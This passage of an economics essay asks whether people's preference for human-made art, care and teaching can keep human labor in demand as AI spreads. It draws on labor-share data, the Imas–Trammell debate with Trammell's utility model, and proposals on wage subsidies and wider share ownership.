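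People may like a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may assume a human made it because they like it. Chen and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, people who prefer human art will spend some of their money on machine-made art if they can't tell the difference. Medicine has the same problem. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied both the real and the stated author of medical answers, and readers found the answers most empathic when a chatbot had written them but readers believed a physician had. A seller who can pass off a machine's writing as human can therefore offer the better text and still charge extra for human work.

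Chess uses arbiters, security checks and account closures to enforce human play. Other trades are still improvising ways to show that a person did the work. The Irish Times reports that some illustrators now film themselves at work for their customers. Software that tries to detect AI writing remains unreliable. The European Union's AI Act requires some labeling, but Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that a song with AI-generated lyrics or backing can go unlabeled if a human keeps final oversight. Even accurate labels may protect fewer hours of paid work than they seem to, because buyers may be satisfied with a small human contribution. TUM School of Management (2026) reports experiments in which people valued AI-assisted art more when the artist, rather than the AI, applied the finishing touches.

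Laboratory results could also overstate or understate the preference. In PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, a researcher who conducted a meta-analysis said the bias against AI art looked particularly strong in online studies, and now wants to test it in galleries and museums. But Abel and Johnson's readers decided in private, and someone who gives a handmade bowl as a present, or hangs a painting where guests will see it, might pay extra partly so that others know a person made it.

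### When people choose the machine

Some buyers already knowingly choose a machine over a human. Waymo's driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in American cities. Most passengers want to arrive safely, and some like having no driver partly because they would rather not make conversation. The extra amount passengers will pay for a human driver can therefore be zero or negative.

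Art collectors have bought AI work too. Christie's 2025 auction *Augmented Intelligence* took $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025), including $277,200 for a single "data painting" by Refik Anadol. But the buyer of that painting was still getting work by a well-known human artist with a history of exhibitions. Collectors can evidently accept the use of AI as long as an artist they have heard of is in charge.

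Mathematicians are now arguing about what their work should produce. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several of the field's most famous open problems. That September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

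If they mean human understanding, a machine can't have it for us, any more than it can enjoy a concert for us. That makes mathematics look more like chess than Haggstrom's comparison with bridges suggests. But the person who gains the understanding is in the position of a customer. A mathematician may find it deeply satisfying to spend a year working through an AI's proof, but that doesn't make it a paid job, just as nobody pays an amateur for enjoying chess every evening.

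To earn a living from understanding mathematics, mathematicians would have to pass that understanding on to people who want it from a human. Students might pay for that if they learn better from a person or prefer one, although an AI that can prove a theorem may also become good at explaining it. Governments and universities could support the field for its own sake, as they support orchestras and the study of ancient languages. But if they fund mathematics now mainly because it is useful, as Haggstrom argues, mathematicians will have to persuade them to pay for human understanding alone once machines supply the useful results.

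## Whether that preference can keep human labor in demand

If people still want human teachers, nurses and musicians however good machines become, that preference would guarantee some paid work for humans. How much depends on what share of their money people spend on it, and economists disagree about whether that share will grow or shrink.

### Pay, jobs and the labor share

The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to people for working. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. As a formula,

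labor share = (average pay × number of workers) / total income.

Labor's share of income can therefore fall while pay and employment both rise, as long as total income rises faster than total pay. Suppose workers receive 60 out of a total income of 100. If machines raise the total to 1,000 and the same workers receive 200, their pay has more than tripled, but labor's share has fallen from 60 to 20 percent.

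The United States has recently seen a mild version of this. Real hourly pay rose by 1.3 percent over 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), yet the labor share ended the year at 53.8 percent, then the lowest on record. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further fall. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes this to a productivity boom, with output growing faster than wages. On a different measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

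Employment has still held up. In a June 2026 debate with Trammell, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that the employment rate for prime-age Americans was at its second-highest peak ever, after the one in 2000. He added that AI had barely shown up in the jobs data, and that changes in accounting may explain the long decline in the labor share. The recent figures show that pay, jobs and the labor share can diverge, but not that AI is the reason.

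Jobs can also survive while pay falls. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whom automatic exchanges replaced between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but at lower pay.

### Why spending might shift towards people

Imas argues from the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent what they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. He expects AI to similarly lower the price of everything that machines can produce, and people to spend much of what they save in the relational sector.

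This depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something grows when income grows by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above one, its share of the budget rises as income grows. For example, a household that spends 20 percent of its budget on human services, with an elasticity of 1.5, will spend about 28 percent on them once its income doubles. Prices may also raise this share, through an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Services that nobody can automate become expensive compared with everything else, so people who still want them have to spend more of their budget on them.

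Imas argues that income matters more than prices in driving structural change, the long movement of spending and workers from farms to factories to services. He relies on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), a study of 39 countries since the Second World War. He reports that income effects explain over 75 percent of structural change. The 2020 draft has a slightly lower figure, over 73 percent of the movement of workers that its model predicts. Earlier work by Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally.

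But Comin and colleagues mainly divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include banking and phone contracts as well as nursing, so the result doesn't show that richer people want more human contact. Imas's evidence from household budgets is more direct. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Still, a family paying for a good school in 2022 had to pay for human teachers, so its spending doesn't show whether it wanted the teachers to be human or wanted teaching that only humans could provide then.

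Imas thinks the demand will be hard to satisfy because people want what others can't have. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen others couldn't get it. This suggests that people will keep wanting exclusive things, but it supports lasting demand for human work only if such work remains the best way to be exclusive.

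The economist Joachim Hubmer found the effect Imas describes in data on all consumer spending. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer 2023) shows that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, so economic growth should raise the labor share. But equipment was also getting cheaper, and producers used it to replace workers. The two effects roughly balanced until about 1980, after which the effect of cheaper equipment was larger and the labor share fell.

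Imas accepts this. He predicts that spending and jobs will shift towards the relational sector and that this will keep the labor share well above zero, but he doesn't claim that the share will rise or even hold. He limits the forecast to rich countries, because poorer ones that depend on making commodities for export may lose their customers to machines.

The relational sector can grow while the labor share of the whole economy falls. As *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) sets out for public services and the private market, the overall labor share is an average of each sector's labor share, weighted by the sector's size. Suppose the relational sector takes 30 percent of spending and pays 80 percent of its income to workers, while the rest of the economy pays them 50 percent. The overall labor share is then 59 percent. If the relational sector grows to half of all spending, but automation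 cuts labor's share elsewhere to 5 percent, the overall share drops to 42.5 percent.

### Trammell's model

Most economic models predict that labor's share of income will fall towards zero once machines can do everything a person can. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how a mild preference for human work could make that prediction wrong, then explains why he thinks the models are probably right anyway.

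One version of his model measures a person's satisfaction as

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human labor that people consume for its own sake. N is the most satisfaction that the available machine-made goods could provide in any quantity. If N is 10, machines can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and human labor can add at most 1, so the example doesn't assume a strong preference for human labor.

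In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the extra satisfaction that one more unit brings. For machine goods that is e^(−K/N), and for human labor it is e^(−L). The number of workers can't grow as the number of machines does, so L can be fixed at 1. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives labor's share of spending:

e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + K e^(−K/N)).

Trammell doesn't publish the percentages below, which come from putting numbers into his formula.

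| Machine output K | N stays at 10 | N rises tenfold when K rises a hundredfold | N rises in step with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

When N stays at 10, people eventually have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. At K = 100 they spend 99 percent of their money on human labor, although it provides only about 6 percent of their satisfaction. Machine goods provide the rest but have become nearly free.

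When N rises in step with K, people keep wanting more from machines because new products keep appearing. The share then simplifies to 1/(1 + K), or about 1 percent at K = 100. Workers have a much smaller part of a much richer world, but they need not be poorer. In this case an hour of human work buys as many machine goods at K = 100 as at K = 10, and the goods are better.

The results in the middle column depend heavily on the speed of invention. If new products fall well behind the growth in output, labor's share stays low for a long time and then rises. The share keeps falling only if invention nearly keeps pace with output indefinitely. That is hard to sustain, though less so if AI does the inventing.

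### Why Trammell expects the share to fall

Trammell thinks invention will keep pace because it has done so before. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Today we spend almost none of our income on singers, because people invented cars and smartphones. He makes the same point with Coca-Cola, whose original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 but has under a fifth now, because rivals kept inventing other sodas.

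He also argues that human services will cost too much time, even if they are free. An evening at a concert is an evening away from whatever else a person could be doing, and machines will keep improving the alternatives. To show this he uses a second formula,

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. One more unit of time with humans adds 1 and takes away N(1 − e^(−K)). Once that second quantity is greater than 1, the person is better off spending no time on human services at all. Trammell expects people who prefer driverless taxis to turn down a ride with a human driver even at no charge.

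That argument works well for taxis but less well for friendship or a child's favorite teacher, where people want to spend time with a person. It also assumes that machine-made experiences improve faster than human experiences that machines could enhance.

Human labor won't be the only scarce thing. Natural beaches and historical artifacts will still be limited, and a patent can keep a new drug scarce. People may also keep spending on weapons, marketing and lawsuits, because their value depends on having more than a rival. If machines provide these things, spending on them could absorb the income that Imas expects to go to people.

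Competition for status may not keep human labor in demand. Rich people can show off by employing a large staff, but they can also compete by owning companies and sports teams, or by having the largest fortune. Those who prefer to compete through what they own save more, so over time they will own more of the world's wealth. Trammell argues that once machines can build machines, two such people trying to outdo each other could in principle drive labor's share of income to zero.

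Imas told Patel that the great industrialists of the past wanted admiration and eventually spent their fortunes on things like libraries. Patel and Trammell answered that this happened largely because the industrialists died, and heirs and foundations then spent the money. Longer lives or better-designed trusts could keep future fortunes from being spent this way. Imas said he had no answer if wealth became so concentrated that a few exceptional people decided the outcome.

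Trammell finds chess the hardest case to fit into his forecast. He grants that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, and finds it hard to imagine that changing for football. He thinks it conceivable that no amount of spending could produce entertainment that people prefer to Carlsen or the footballer Lionel Messi. But he calculates that wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Even at ten times that share, they would be less than an eighth of what American workers receive now.

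### How much of the economy resembles chess

Imas replies that performers are the wrong group to count. His relational sector includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects machines to take over the paperwork in these jobs and leave workers the part that patients or pupils want a person to do. A doctor might spend the day explaining diagnoses and comforting people instead of filling in insurance forms.

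He also treats the spending of today's rich as a clue to the future. They can choose from many machine-made goods but still buy handmade clothes and personal service. In his view, craftsmen lost their customers during industrialization because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap factory-made chair, and demand for handmade goods could return as households get richer.

Trammell replied in the comments under Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer, spend almost nothing on human performers. Today's billionaires may buy personal service only because nobody has yet invented the products they would like better. We can infer from their budgets what people would buy if they became richer today, but not what they would buy after another century of inventions.

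He conceded that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a great deal over time. Imas agreed that this was where they differed. They now disagree about how much of a nurse's or teacher's pay is for being human. Past spending can't settle that, because hospitals and schools have until now needed people to do work that machines couldn't.

The 50 million figure is therefore the size of the industries where Imas hopes to find the preference, and the share of pay in those industries that depends on it could be far smaller. He told Patel that nobody has the necessary data. To get it, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay for the same service with one human task left in it and with none. The early evidence is mixed. In the market experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), labeling games as human-made did not raise what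 buyers would pay.

Formal models can't settle the question, because their results depend on what the modeler assumes about these tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation spreads as data accumulate, eventually outweighs Baumol's cost disease, and drives capital's share of income towards 100 percent. But machines take over every task in that model, so it excludes the goods that Imas and Trammell are arguing about.

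### Who earns the money and who can pay

Even a high labor share might not mean that most people can earn a living, because it includes film stars' fees as well as nurses' salaries. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could keep it high while everyone else's wages shrank to almost nothing as a share of the economy. Pay in chess is already this uneven, with a handful of players earning well and a few thousand people barely getting by. Pay is much more even in nursing and teaching, because a nurse can't care for a million patients at once. Imas's wider category therefore matters for who gets paid as well as for the total.

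Customers also need an income. Patel pointed out that people who sell services to one another will still want machine-made goods, so money will keep flowing from them to the owners of the machines. A barber and a music teacher can pay each other indefinitely, but they can't keep buying machine-made food or medicine unless some money comes back from the owners. If they own no shares and receive no benefits, that happens only when owners buy human services. Cheap goods would make a small income easier to live on, but most people would still depend on the tastes of a few owners.

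Imas doubts that the economy as a whole would shrink for lack of customers. He told Patel that this would happen only if the owners wanted nothing more and also stopped investing. That is unlikely, but an economy can keep growing by building data centers for the owners while their former employees remain poor.

Wider ownership would address this more directly. Trammell suggested that governments could raise a broad tax, use it to buy shares and give them to everyone. People would then receive part of the income machines generate, and could spend some of it on human teachers or musicians. Choosing the right shares would be difficult, because nobody knows which companies will collect the profits. Imas prefers ownership to a government check, which the next government could cancel. People can now earn a living by working, and he thinks it would be dangerous to lose that and depend on elected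 officials for basic needs.

Ozimek is less worried about income. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, he argues that if AI makes the country rich enough to cause an inequality problem, it will also provide the money to fix it. He considers redistributing that money a political problem, not an economic one. Redistribution would also create work, since ordinary people with more money would eat out more and hire more personal trainers.

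He and his colleague Ben Glasner would add a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up what employers pay. If a café would pay a waiter $10 an hour and the waiter won't work for less than $18, an $8 subsidy creates a job that wouldn't otherwise exist. Ozimek recognizes that the policy needs some demand for human work to build on. If the café would pay nothing, the government would have to cover the whole wage, and the subsidy would become a jobs program. A modest human premium could therefore support many more jobs with the subsidy than without it, provided that voters and the owners of the machines agree to pay.

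### Other reasons to employ people

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every useful task better than people. He describes three limits to automation, one of which is the preference for human work.

Another is comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the work for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or cook 5 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up a whole report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write and the person to cook.

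This gives people something to do whether or not anyone cares who did it, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. The machine could cook the person's five meals in three minutes. If an hour of machine time costs $20, those three minutes cost $1, so nobody will pay the person more than $1 an hour. Susskind's own models include cases in which wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Patel added that companies built around very fast machines might not want to slow them down by including people.

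Susskind uses chess to illustrate the preference limit. He argues that people admire achievement relative to what humans can do, just as they value human art and want some comfort to come from someone who can feel. But he doubts that people would stick to these preferences regardless of what they gave up. Someone who likes having a human doctor may choose a machine that is much more likely to find cancer, and later generations may come to admire art because an AI made it.

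The remaining limit is the moral belief, held by many people, that a human ought to pass sentence on a criminal or decide to fire a weapon, even if a machine would decide better. This belief could protect jobs even where no customer would pay extra for a human, because the law can require a human judge whatever the defendant prefers. Susskind thinks such beliefs will last only among people who care about how a decision is made regardless of its results. Trammell expects even the legal protections to be temporary, since countries that use AI to govern more efficiently may outcompete those that don't.
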